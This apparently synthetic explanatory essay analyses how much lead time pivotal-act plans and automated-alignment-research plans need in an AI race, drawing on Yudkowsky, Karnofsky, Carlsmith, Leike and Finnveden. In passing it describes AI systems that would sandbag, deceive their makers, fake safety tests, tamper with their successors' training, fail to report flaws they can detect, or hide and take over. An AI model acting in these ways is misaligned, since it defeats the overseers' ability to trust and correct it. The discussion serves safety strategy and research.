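# How much lead time pivotal-act plans and automated-alignment-research plans need, and whether an AI race leaves it

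## The two plans and the time each must fit into

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what the people who build and use them intend. It matters most for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A superintelligence with goals nobody intended could permanently take control from humanity, and no developer yet has a reliable way to rule that out.

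Several companies are competing to build such systems. Whichever reaches a given level of capability first will be alone there for a while, and during that time its leaders can choose to go slowly. Once others catch up, the pace depends on the least careful of them. In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, the grantmaker and AI strategist Holden Karnofsky (2022) imagined a company named Magma in this position. Magma has to weigh "action risk", the danger that its own system turns out misaligned, against "inaction risk", the danger that it holds back and a less cautious developer deploys something just as powerful.

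The value of a head start depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If that took decades, a lead of some months would matter commercially but have little other importance. The essay *The Problem* argues that superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI quickly, because computers that can do a task at all usually go on to do it much faster and better than people. In that case, the leader's few months may be most of the time anyone gets with AI that is strong enough to help but not yet strong enough to be lethal. There are two well-known plans for using that time.

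### A decisive act

A pivotal act is an action, usually carried out with a powerful AI, that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and his usual example appears in a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. In it, the first developer has its AI design self-replicating nanosystems and uses them only to melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI developers train their models on. Yudkowsky uses this example as a stand-in for a different act he has in mind, for which he says an AI would be easier to align. He chose it because it needs about as powerful an AI as the real act and is about as far outside acceptable politics.

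The pivotal-act plan requires less than full alignment. The AI has to carry out one very large task without killing everyone, but it doesn't have to be fit to run the world afterwards. Someone still has to solve the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence, and the act mostly gives them more time to do it without rivals racing them.

Earlier usage was broader and counted a very large speed-up in alignment research as a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, covers any good event that overturns the strategic situation and drastically raises the chance of success. One of its examples is an AI that uploads some fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. They would live through about 27 years in a calendar day, and could put decades or centuries of unhurried work into alignment. The entry counts the uploading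 as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail.

Ngo linked the two plans in the 2021 conversation by proposing, as a pivotal act, to "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". A short wiki page, also titled *Pivotal act*, lists this as an example based on that exchange. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to solve alignment would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He regards that as more dangerous than engineering nanosystems, so he thinks anyone who could do it safely should do some other pivotal act first. For questions of timing, it is also better to keep the two plans separate, because melting the GPUs stops competitors, while even a fast research programme leaves them running.

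### Research done by the AIs themselves

Automated alignment research means using AI systems to do most of the research needed to make more capable AI systems safe. The standard example is OpenAI's plan, which *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes as building a human-level automated alignment researcher and then using it to align stronger systems. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), OpenAI has since disbanded the team responsible, but the same goal is a key focus of Anthropic's alignment group. The paper criticizes AI companies because none had published a detailed plan for achieving it.

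In the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research, the milestone is an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Building one is probably much easier than building an aligned superintelligence, and it cannot be harder, since an aligned superintelligence would qualify as one. Human researchers are slow and scarce, so if AI labour speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on them, they will run out of time.

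Carlsmith distinguishes this milestone from handoff, which is when a developer lets its AI systems run safety research, train their successors and set strategy without checking most of the work. Human supervisors can keep checking an alignment MVP's results, and its safety may depend on this. Some versions of the plan still aim for handoff, and those need more evidence that the AIs are trustworthy before they can finish.

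### Whose arrival sets the deadline

Lead time is how long the next developer will take to reach the leader's present level of capability. For both plans, the deadline depends on the lead over the next reckless developer, which is at least as long as the lead over the runner-up and may be much longer. A careful company that catches up may also stop there, or pool its safety work with the leader's. In Karnofsky's later essay, *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis*, Magma seeks deals and even mergers with such companies. A reckless company that catches up will train the next system regardless, which ends the time available.

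It is not always possible to tell in advance who will be reckless, because a company that looked careful while comfortably ahead may behave differently in second place. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the worry that a technological lead might become a decisive advantage, and that fear of this could push otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

Theft can also suddenly cut a lead to almost zero, however far behind the thief's own research was. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has the model. Karnofsky gives the example of an incautious actor who steals the weights of a powerful, unaligned Magma system and can deploy it with little further effort.

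### Two conditions

In notation made up for this reference, write L for the lead time over the next reckless developer, counted from the day the leader has a system strong enough for the plan. Let A be the time needed to align that system well enough for the act, and E the time needed to execute the act. The first plan works only if

A + E < L

Yudkowsky guessed that, in the best case, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a very few actors had such systems.

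For the second plan, let W be the research required, measured in the months it would take human researchers without AI help. Let s be the factor by which AI speeds the work up, and T the testing time that the speed-up does not touch, such as long training runs and the hours people need to read and check results. Let R be the research window, the period in which AI systems can do useful alignment research and no dangerous successor exists anywhere. The plan works only if

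W / s + T < R

Each plan needs enough time, but having it doesn't guarantee success. A developer with plenty of time could still destroy the wrong thing in a pivotal act or trust a bad result from automated alignment research.

In the second inequality, raising s shrinks only the first term, so if testing alone takes longer than the window, the plan fails however large the speed-up. The failures that Carlsmith lists fit into the same terms. AIs that secretly withhold their best work lower s, as does a shortage of good examples to train them on. Research that is hard to evaluate raises T. He also allows that even unlimited research at top-human level might not be enough, in which case W has no finite value for these systems and the plan cannot work. He separately lists running out of time despite having a capable and safe AI researcher, and he calls practical failures of this kind "extremely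 serious".

### How the window closes

The window closes when either the leader or a rival builds the dangerous successor. The first deadline comes from what Karnofsky calls action risk, and the second from what he calls inaction risk.

The window can close from inside the leading company faster than its managers expect. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an 18-month takeoff at full speed, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of the distance takes about 15 months and the second half about 3, because better models speed up the research that produces their successors. Gan takes the 18-month total from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, and the acceleration depends on Gan's assumption that research becomes ten times as fast over the course of the takeoff. If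 the real pattern is similar, a company that plans to stop at the halfway point but stops three months late would already have AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, or be close to it.

A leader can prevent this by halting. It is then spending its lead, which means slowing or stopping capability work to do safety work while rivals catch up. From then on, only a rival can close the window, so the window lasts about as long as the leader's remaining lead over the next reckless developer. (It is slightly longer, because the rival must still get from the leader's level to a dangerous one, but the difference is small if takeoff is fast.) If the leader keeps training instead, it can hold its lead for as long as it outpaces the others, but it is then moving toward building the dangerous successor itself. A large lead therefore gives a long window only if the leader is willing to spend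 that lead.

The leader may have to keep some of its lead in reserve. In the *Distillation of the AI 2040 Alignment Roadmap*, a summary of a plan attached to an AI Futures Project scenario, the leader uses most of its lead for a pause and then hands off to its AIs. The AIs then need some remaining lead to stay ahead of competitors or find a way to stall them.

It is also uncertain whether there will be a distinct window. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" where AI systems can radically improve safety but cannot yet disempower humanity, given the precautions in place. He doubts that it will last long and is not certain we will get the benefit of one. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) forecasts uneven, continuous improvement by many developers at once, with no buffer between the first expert AI scientist and the wide use of AI agents in high-stakes settings. If so, R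 has no obvious starting point. AI help with alignment and the danger from AI would both arrive gradually, so a company would find it hard to know when to start using its lead.

### A six-month lead

In an invented case, a leader has just finished a system that does research about as well as top human experts, and the leader stops training anything stronger. A careful competitor will match the system in two months and a reckless one in six. Only the reckless competitor sets a deadline, so L is six months. R is also six months because the leader has stopped.

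If the leader's engineers need four months to align the system for a pivotal act and one month to carry it out, the plan takes five months and fits within the lead. A one-month delay in the alignment work would use up the remaining time.

Suppose the leader prefers automated alignment research instead. The work would take today's human researchers ten years, or 120 months. AI makes it 30 times as fast, so it takes four months, and testing adds one. The total is again five months, and the plan fits. With a speed-up of 20, the total is seven months and the plan no longer fits. If testing takes three months instead of one, the speed-up has to exceed 40 for the plan to fit.

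With the same numbers, the plans can also fail in other ways. If the leader does not stop, and its next training run produces a dangerous system after three months, the research plan fails even though the reckless competitor is still far behind. If the leader reserves six weeks of its lead for its AIs to use after handoff, only four and a half months remain for work that needs five. And if somebody steals the weights in month two and deploys them, both plans fail, because each needed five months.

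I have so far treated "six months" as the time the reckless competitor needs to catch a leader that has halted.

 People often mean something else by a lead, namely calendar lag: the competitor is today where the leader was six months ago. Gan shows how far the two can differ. In the model a follower advances partly through its own research, at speed a, and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas, which closes a share δ of the capability gap G each month. When the leader halts there is less and less left to absorb, so the follower slows down as it approaches. Catching up takes

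(1/δ) · ln(1 + δG/a)

months. If absorbed ideas account for about 80 percent of the follower's progress at the start, this comes to twice the calendar lag, so a follower six months behind needs twelve months. Gan took the six and the twelve from AI Futures Project and fitted the share of absorbed ideas to them, so the twelve is no independent evidence that real leaders have that long. The model does show what the answer depends on. Give the follower as much compute as the leader, still six months behind, and it catches up in 4.4 months, since it covers the same ground with more computing power than the leader had at the time.

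In the example, each plan takes five months. Both would finish with seven months to spare against the first follower, but neither would finish in time against the second, even though a comparison of the companies' current models would show the same six-month lag for both followers.

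## The case for a decisive act by the first developer

Yudkowsky argues for a pivotal act because he believes that no leader will have time to solve alignment before others catch up, so the leader has to use its short lead to get a longer one. He argued this in September 2021, with Ngo and in answers to questions from invited researchers. He argued it again in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will kill everyone. AGI is AI that can do roughly the whole range of human intellectual work.

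### How the capability spreads

In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky expected somebody else to build an AGI and destroy the world "3 months or 2 years later". In *AGI Ruin*, he writes that five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leader can. The pivotal act must prevent anyone from destroying the world "in six months or three years". He also describes Facebook's AI laboratory catching up in six months and an open-source group after one year.

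He doesn't derive any of these figures, and the longest is twelve times the shortest. That range doesn't undermine his argument, which requires only that the interval be shorter than the time alignment takes. Anyone trying to carry out the plan would need a better estimate, because a one-year project fits easily within a two-year lead but not within a three-month one.

He imagines a system that becomes more capable when it gets more computing power, and a long period in which turning it up too far would kill everyone. In his scenario, Google DeepMind builds it first. If nobody steals the code at once, a second developer has the technology about a year later, and if that developer is Anthropic, it might also hold back. Within about two years the technology reaches Facebook's laboratory, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal copies from one another. The first three groups to have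 it may all leave it at a safe setting, but he expects a fourth to turn it up too far.

To illustrate why the number of developers matters, suppose each has an 80 percent chance of restraint, independently of the others. A lone leader would then be fairly safe, but the chance that a leader and five followers all hold back is about 26 percent. At 95 percent each, it is about 74 percent. Real developers watch each other, so their choices wouldn't be independent, which could make it more or less likely that they all hold back. A cautious leader might set an example, but Yudkowsky worried more about leaders who move too fast because they fear an arms race.

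### Why restraint and weak systems don't stop the next builder

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an agreement among the biggest developers not to build AGI would only delay it, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. His reason is that GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, which reduce the computing power needed for AGI, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build it.

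He still favoured cooperation. In a preface to the published transcript of his talk with the invited researchers, he wrote that developers who would rather not destroy the world should work with whoever is in the lead, because a world that ends a year later is better than one that ends immediately. But he knew of no way to hold back the next competitor for more than a couple of years, even in plausible best cases. The measures he considered were closing off research, making agreements between the groups that have AGI, and persuading foreign security officials that running stolen AGI code is as bad as a full nuclear launch.

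One participant asked about stirring up public fear of AI research. Yudkowsky asked what the point of a delay of three months or two years would be if everyone died at the end of it. Another participant said that public hostility to human genetic modification had surely slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky answered that the public can't be steered so precisely, and that politicians might turn the fear into a reason to build AGI first. A delay would be useful if alignment research were making steady progress, but he thought it was making almost none.

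The leading developer might instead build only weak, safe systems. *AGI Ruin* compares this to building a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to prevent Facebook's laboratory from destroying the world six months later. In a 2021 discussion, a participant proposed a more useful system that would work only on well-specified problems, with people approving each action only once they understood why it was good. Yudkowsky replied that nothing an AI could do under those conditions would be powerful enough to save the world.

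The participant then suggested building up to nanosystems step by step, using AI only to speed up work that people know how to check. Yudkowsky thought this would come about 50 years of normal research too late, because someone would have used stolen code to do things the easy way long before then. When the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed running only software that carries a machine-checked proof of safe behaviour, Yudkowsky asked whether he was picturing AGI built 70 years later by very different methods. He added that the properties anyone can prove about AI made of huge arrays of learned numbers, such as limits on rounding errors, have no bearing on whether the AI kills people.

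This leaves the possibility of a "pivotal weak act", something an AI could do that is too weak to be dangerous but strong enough to stop every other project. *AGI Ruin* argues that none exists. If people could work out such an act themselves, they could do it now. If they need an AI to find the plan, they can't foresee everything the plan will do, so they can't check it before it runs. An AI that gives scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, for example, would be safe but wouldn't stop Facebook's AI lab.

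He was just as dismissive of acts that need no AI. *Pivotal Act Intentions*, in which the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues against planning to shut down rivals by force, suggests that humanity develop ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse weapons. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "obviously impossible in real life", and that its supporters should first try the much simpler job of getting gain-of-function research banned. (Gain-of-function research makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.)

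The argument against weak acts assumes that people lack an idea they couldn't have had themselves, but what they lack could also be labour. An AI might do work that people understand, in quantities they could never manage, and people could check samples of it. This doesn't establish that enough checkable work would stop every dangerous project. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who answered the essay within about a week, thought that many smaller contributions could reduce the risk without one dramatic act.

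### Why he expected alignment to take longer than the lead

Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects alignment to take a long time even by this low standard, which requires neither proofs nor perfect values.

*AGI Ruin* argues that alignment is hard mainly because it has to work on the first try. If an unaligned system kills everyone, its builders can't learn from the failure. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that turned out to work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without the textbook, but with unlimited retries, they would find those methods within about a hundred years. On this view, nearly all of the time goes into finding out which ideas work.

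His example from machine learning is the activation function, the simple formula that each unit of a neural network applies to its input. For decades researchers mostly used the sigmoid, which is complicated and fragile. It took them that long to find and adopt its replacement, ReLU, even though ReLU is just max(x, 0) and works much better.

He expects many of the problems to appear only in systems that are already dangerous, which would limit how much starting early helps. An AI can't seriously consider deceiving its makers and escaping until it is able to do so. Researchers can stage such situations with weaker systems, but they have to guess which problems to stage, and a fix that works in the staged version may not work in the real one. He also expects capability to rise quickly at some point, so that many safeguards fail at about the same time. A team with two years might then use up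 most of that time before its hardest problems appeared.

Finding a problem also doesn't give developers more time. *AGI Ruin* describes a scenario in which DeepMind looks inside a medium-strength system, discovers that it is planning to kill everyone, and refuses to run it. DeepMind still doesn't know how to build a good system, and Facebook's laboratory destroys the world two years later anyway.

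The same difficulties apply to the AI that carries out the act. Yudkowsky expected the time needed to align that AI (A in the previous section's notation) to exceed L by itself. He told the invited researchers that, in the two years before the world ended, even developers who coordinated with each other couldn't align an AI that builds a nanosystem. He therefore argued for a decisive act without predicting that one would work. He thought everyone would probably die, and that if they survived, it would be because an unexpected discovery had made alignment much easier and somebody had used it for a pivotal act in time.

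### Why secrecy had to begin years before

Even after such a discovery, he expected the remaining work to take some minimum amount of time, so a developer hoping to use it would need to protect its lead well before then. If a company starts keeping secrets only in the last months, when everyone can see that the system will scale to AGI, almost all the ingredients are already public. Several others then need about three more months of work.

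Yudkowsky described the time left before AGI as a common resource that researchers use up by publishing. They use the least by keeping a result internal, and progressively more by announcing it, explaining the method in a paper, releasing the code, and releasing the trained model. Each step also brings them more prestige, so the researchers who use up the most time benefit the most. He didn't expect them to act against their own interests, so he wanted companies, DeepMind in particular, to let researchers keep discoveries to themselves without losing pay or promotion.

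Keeping results inside the company wouldn't be enough. He expected that if 150 people knew an idea, some would mention it to outsiders over a beer, and that anyone with system administrator access could copy the code once things visibly began to go wrong. He wanted sealed groups inside companies, and said that even five vetted people at Anthropic, working apart from the rest, would be a step forward. He thought no large closed project full of trustworthy people existed yet.

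A developer partly determines its lead, L, years before its system is strong enough for a decisive act, through what it publishes and whom it hires. A leader that wants an extra year at the end can't get it by becoming careful only then.

### What the act does to the clock

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a leader is 18 months ahead of the next reckless developer, and aligning a superintelligence would take ten years. If the leader tries to do that directly, it will finish eight and a half years too late. If it can instead align a more limited AI in 12 months and use it to stop everyone else in another three, it finishes with three months to spare. It then has the ten years it needs, provided the act keeps working for that long. Yudkowsky has this kind of plan in mind, and he asks for so much power in a single act because delaying rivals by only one year would leave the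 leader far short of the time it needs.

How long the act's effect lasts depends on what the act does. Melting every GPU once would leave the chip factories and the published algorithms intact, so manufacturers could start again. To make the effect last ten years, the leader would have to keep destroying new chips or stop people from making them. E, the time needed to execute the act, covers only the start of this campaign, but the AI would have to stay safe throughout.

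The act also gives the leader more time to align a superintelligence, but not a second try. *AGI Ruin* describes the time limit and the single try as two constraints, and judges that either one alone would make alignment a terrifying challenge by historical standards. The leader has to align the AI that performs the act under both constraints. After the act, the builders of a later superintelligence can study weaker systems for as long as they like, but they still can't repeat the final step if it kills them.

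### Factories, parts and governments

A commenter on *Pivotal Act Intentions* who had worked on hardware and software systems objected that a pivotal act depends more on resources and time than on intelligence. In their experience, finding the solution to an engineering problem took less than 1 percent of the effort, and the rest went into making it work. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster than people would save almost none of the effort spent on making the solution work.

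Delivery times for parts support the objection. To build the first nanomachines, the project would need new processors, power supplies and assembly machines, and first the tools to make them. Standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive in normal times, and some took a year or more during the chip shortage. A single order would therefore use up a three-month lead. Nearly every new machine also has something fail, and the engineers then have to find the fault, redesign and often order again. Three rounds of ordering would take eight to ten months, not counting the work between them. A perfect design wouldn't fully solve this, because human contractors would still connect some of the wires wrongly.

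A cyberattack needs no factory, but the commenter doubted that one could disable all of the rivals' machines. By the commenter's estimate, Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, destroyed perhaps only 10 percent of them, even though it was built for one known target, probably by two states. A pivotal act has to reach every serious rival. Some rivals keep their systems off the internet, and many have spare GPUs in storage that a cyberattack can't reach.

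Another commenter replied that nanotechnology designed by an AI should be compared with life, not electronics, since cells copy themselves from cheap, common ingredients without a factory. *AGI Ruin* describes a route like this, in which an AI that wants to kill everyone emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades somebody to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a tiny factory. The objector agreed in principle but thought the first self-copying machine would still take a long time. Pfizer had been working to cut the production time for a batch of its COVID-19 vaccine from 15 weeks to 8. It already had a production line, and the vaccine molecule carries instructions for only one protein. Eight weeks fits inside a three-month lead but leaves only about five weeks to align the AI.

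I think the objection shows that E can't be close to zero. It is less useful for estimating E's size, because the estimates are for nanomachines and computer worms. Yudkowsky hasn't disclosed the act he really has in mind, so nobody else can estimate how long it would take.

The objector also accepted that an unaligned AI trying to take over would face the same delays. If a reckless rival's AI takes eight months to build what it needs, the world has up to eight months on top of the leader's lead. The leader couldn't rely on all of that time, though, because it would then be acting against a hostile AI that was already running and probably hiding.

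A long building project is also hard to conceal, because it would cost billions of dollars, technicians would talk, and competitors would try to hire them. A government that learned a company had AGI might take it over. One reply in the same comments was that the project wouldn't need to be kept secret from the state if a state owned or backed it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that a government in charge of the first AGI would be more likely than a company to carry out a pivotal act, but with a greater risk of escalation to nuclear war. It also predicts that if nobody acts, self-improving AGIs will spread until somebody tells one to hide, improve itself and take over.

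Yudkowsky told the invited researchers that a government project would be much more hopeless than DeepMind and harder to improve. A government seizure would also delay the project at the worst moment, while officials learned what they had taken and foreign rivals kept working. But a government can order other domestic companies to stop, which no company can do. If the nearest reckless competitor were domestic and the foreign ones were well behind, a seizure could leave the project with more time than it had before.

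### Hurry inside the project

Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that the people in charge might still rush even if the act permanently prevented any outsider from building a dangerous AI. He uses a scenario that deliberately favors the plan.

In the scenario, a group of people keep improving a method for making themselves smarter, and try each new version on a quarter of the group. They build a limited AI that uploads them, gives them unlimited time to think, keeps them sane and removes every outside threat. If a majority votes for it, the limited AI will launch a sovereign AI, which acts on its own goals across the whole world. A majority can also take away a member's vote. The group already has a popular proposal for the sovereign AI's goals and plans to study it slowly.

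Then the most recently enhanced members notice that the process has changed their values. If the others find out, these members may lose their votes and any influence over the sovereign AI's design. They can keep that influence only by getting the AI launched before anyone notices. They are the cleverest people in the group and probably the most persuasive, and they have a reasonable argument for launching early, since further enhancement might produce powerful minds with alien values. So the group launches the AI early, with goals that nobody has properly examined.

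Cederborg describes a flaw that went unnoticed for years in a well-known proposal for such a goal. One version of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer, uses a kind of parliament to settle disagreements. This parliament gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake.

A shorter version of the scenario works without enhanced humans. Ordinary voters control the limited AI, and launching a sovereign AI takes two thirds of the vote. One side has the votes now but loses a little support each year, so it has a reason to launch while it still can. Company founders who expect to lose control of their board could have the same reason.

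A reader objected that a pivotal act must, by definition, buy ample time. Cederborg answered that his scenario fits Arbital's broader definition, but offered to change the title anyway. The choice of term matters little, because a leader who has stopped every rival has the same problem whatever the act is called.

Cederborg doesn't estimate how likely this scenario is, and uses it to argue that people should start examining proposed goals for AI now. The scenario also implies that the ten years in the earlier example are an upper limit, because the research gets that long only if the act holds and nobody inside the project has both a reason to hurry and the power to do so. A developer could lower the risk of someone inside rushing by settling who may launch what and how long they must wait, but this also has to be done before the act, when the developer has the least time to spare.

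### The time assumptions in 2026

*AGI Ruin* claimed that the world could not just decide not to build AGI, because the ingredients were everywhere. A reviewer who went through the essay point by point in 2026 judged that this was probably wrong. Since the essay was written, the computing power needed to train leading models had grown exponentially, and producing those models took the close cooperation of hundreds of thousands of people. The reviewer thought existing governments were perfectly able to prevent AGI from being built for more than two years, even with better algorithms, if they were serious about it. Yudkowsky, who wrote the essay, now calls for a global halt.

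Commenters replied that Yudkowsky had accepted that powerful actors could delay the deadline and denied only that they could remove it, and that somebody in a small country with enough GPUs might still build powerful AI eventually. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A halt of five or ten years is only a delay, but it would provide as much time as a pivotal act was supposed to, and nobody would have to align a powerful AI first. The review suggests that governments might also be able to extend the deadline, but it doesn't show that followers will take longer than Yudkowsky guessed if governments don't act.

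The reviewer also found that the sudden jump in capability hadn't arrived by the spring of 2026, although developers were already using AI heavily in their own research. If models keep improving in small steps, each generation only has to help make the next one safe. The argument against weak acts also leaves out the useful work models can do that people can check. The models could search an entire program for security flaws overnight, for example, and if the models explained their work, the reviewer expected to understand all of it.

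One commenter answered that steady progress in capability doesn't mean a steady rise in danger. Several versions in a row may look harmless because they are harmless. The next may be only slightly more capable, but capable enough to fake its safety tests and tamper with its successors' training. If that is right, a developer could get years of reassuring results and learn very little from them about how much time it had left.

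## The case for spending the lead on automated alignment research

Yudkowsky estimated how many years human researchers would need to solve alignment, and a lead of a few months is tiny by comparison. Supporters of automated alignment research accept that the lead may be this short, but they argue that AI could do decades of research in that time, because a developer can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its chips allow, and the copies work day and night.

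Jan Leike made the boldest version of this claim in July 2023, when he co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike called a fast takeoff reasonably likely. To keep up with one, he wanted automated researchers that could do "thousands of years of equivalent work within every week".

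Leike expected AI to take over one type of task after another, while people concentrated on whatever was left. If AI does 99 percent of the tasks in almost no time, people can spend all their time on the remaining 1 percent, and the team's output rises 100-fold. At 99.9 percent, it rises 1,000-fold. A team of 52 people normally does one year of work a week, so it would do ten years of work a week at 90 percent automation, a hundred at 99 percent and a thousand at 99.9 percent. Nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last few percent of tasks.

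An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do capability research, so it might shorten the time available for alignment research as much as it speeds that research up. Leike replied that large training runs take months, and the developer can use its present system while it trains the next one. He also argued that alignment has far fewer researchers than capability work, so if both groups get the same help, alignment gains more in proportion. The argument about training runs is weaker if AI improves quickly within a run or without a new one. Leike's own examples of fast progress were game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, which improved a lot from one week to the next.

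He also thought that a developer could accept a less capable AI researcher in exchange for being able to trust it. The developer could give the AI small, well-defined tasks and have people judge each step. A chatbot with those limits would lose customers, but an in-house researcher only has to be useful to its owner. He was right about the market, but the limits still slow the research, and rivals may not accept them for their own AI researchers.

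Leike expected the first automated researchers to start by working out how to align a somewhat better version of themselves, not superintelligence. That version would then do the same for the next. A developer following this route keeps training new systems during the research window, and each time it must have the alignment method ready before the more capable system.

Karnofsky's scenario assumes that an imaginary company, Magma, has more than six months but less than two years before anyone else is likely to deploy transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Magma can use the time for alignment research and share the results with competitors to make their systems safer too. Its AIs can also find and repair security holes that a hostile AI would exploit. If this holds off the danger for a while, Magma can use the extra time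 to build more capable safe systems. It could repeat this process many times, so it may end up with more time than its initial lead. Karnofsky thought a lot depended on whether capability would jump suddenly, since a big jump could leave Magma supervising systems its methods weren't designed for.

### What one month of lead could hold

Lukas Finnveden, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put numbers on this in 2023. If a developer trained a model for a year on a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023, the usual rule of thumb for balancing a model's size against its training data implies a model with about 11 trillion weights, trained on about 220 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). That is 7 million tokens a second. Generating a token takes about a third of the computing needed to train on one, so after training the same chips could generate roughly 20 million tokens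 a second. Finnveden's earlier post *Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* gives the more exact figure of 23 million.

He then assumed that 100 tokens advance alignment as much as one second of a human researcher's work. At that rate, the chips would do 230,000 seconds' worth of human research every second.

Finnveden guessed that a virtual researcher would generate a single stream of text at about 50 tokens a second. If it needed 100 tokens in a row to match one second of human thought, it would think at half human speed. But he assumed that the 100 tokens could be split into ten parallel streams of ten and then combined. Each stream would take a fifth of a second, so the researcher would think five times as fast as a person. It would also work 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it would do 15 months of human work in one month.

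Finnveden concluded that every month of lead is worth 15,000 researchers working for 15 months. The 15,000 seems to be too low by a factor of three. Each virtual researcher uses ten streams of 50 tokens, or 500 tokens a second, so the number that can run at once is

23,000,000 / 500 = 46,000

Finnveden seems to have divided the 230,000 by 15. The 15 includes the tripling for longer working hours, but the 230,000 doesn't, so he should have divided by five. Corrected, a month of lead gives 46,000 × 15 = 690,000 months of one person's work, which is 57,500 years, or about 13,000 years per week of lead. His original figure gives more than 4,000 years per week, so both are on the scale that Leike hoped for.

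A six-month lead would give each of the 46,000 researchers seven and a half years of working time. Finnveden also considered a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power in four months instead of twelve. The developer would need 3,000 times as many chips, and the model would be about 32 times as large, so each copy would need 32 times as much computing power to run. The chips could therefore run roughly 100 times as many researchers. He estimated 1.5 million, which the correction raises to 4.6 million.

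The quality of the inputs matters more than the factor of three. The hardware count dates from early 2023, and the world has many more AI chips now. Finnveden wrote that he had more or less made up the 100 tokens. If the true number is 1,000 and the extra tokens can all run in parallel, the estimate falls to 4,600 researchers. He was also unsure how the parallel streams would add up. If they don't help at all, the same chips run 460,000 researchers at half human speed, and each does only a month and a half of work in a month. The total work is unchanged, but research in which every experiment depends on the last would go ten times more slowly.

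At 15 times human speed, a team as large as today's would need eight months to complete the ten-year research programme in the earlier invented example. Testing would take another month, so the team would miss a six-month deadline. The additional researchers would have to roughly double the pace to meet it. That seems a modest demand for tens of thousands of researchers, but they help only where the work can be divided. They also need chips for their experiments, and Finnveden's calculation uses all the chips to run the researchers themselves.

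### Keeping the lead until the stopping point

In Finnveden's account, the leader preserves its lead at first. A cautious group of developers that is some months ahead can stay that far ahead if none of its technology leaks and it moves as fast as its rivals will when they reach the same level. The second condition is harder to meet than it sounds, because by then the rivals may be using AI to speed up their own research. If the leader chooses not to do this and takes twelve months to make progress that later takes its rivals six, it loses six months of its lead. To preserve its lead, it therefore has to be the first to automate capability research.

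When going further would create a serious risk of AI takeover, the leader stops all capability work and puts everything into alignment, with its original lead intact. Finnveden offered this as a simplification. He thought a real leader should become more careful gradually, which might make it lose some of its lead before it stops. His leader also uses the whole lead for research, whereas the leader in the AI 2040 roadmap saves some for its AIs to use after handoff.

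Theft would break the first condition completely, and the leader would mainly have enabled careless developers to build superintelligence sooner. Selling access to the model could also shorten the lead, because a system on public sale is likely to reveal something about how the leader built it. But training is expensive, so a leader that needs the income can't easily keep its best system to itself for long.

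The company also has to go through with the halt. Finnveden expected this to take support throughout the organisation, commitments made in advance or pressure from regulators. He found it easy to imagine well-meaning people misjudging the risks and failing catastrophically. How much work the AIs could safely do would depend on the alignment research completed before the halt. The leader would also need good evidence that the AIs are safe, and getting that evidence is harder than making them safe. He therefore thought automated research might rescue an otherwise hopeless situation, but that it would be much safer for all developers to slow down together.

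Of his caveats, the need for human supervision could reduce the numbers most. Suppose a person needs one hour to check 100 hours of an AI's research. Checking the output of 46,000 virtual researchers would then take 6,900 people working full time. A company with 100 qualified reviewers could check about 1.4 percent of it. That would still be 10,000 months of research every month, far more than the reviewers could produce themselves. But this estimate assumes that people can still read the work. Finnveden imagined AIs that invent new programming languages and write huge programs in them, leaving a person to decide whether one line makes the program insecure.

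Leike agreed that nobody could inspect the work of millions of virtual researchers in detail. He relied on the idea that judging research is easier than doing it, and that AI assistants can make judging easier still. For example, one AI writes a program and a second points out a bug that the human reviewer would have missed. To test the assistants, researchers can plant bugs and compare how many of them reviewers find with and without help. They can also compare the flaws a model can detect with the ones it mentions when asked for a critique. A wide gap would mean that reviewers aren't hearing about problems the model could have reported.

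### Evaluation, scheming and resources

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sets out three conditions. People must be able to judge the research, the AIs must not get away with undermining it, and the project must have enough time, computing power, staff and data. Failing to meet any of these conditions can use up the lead.

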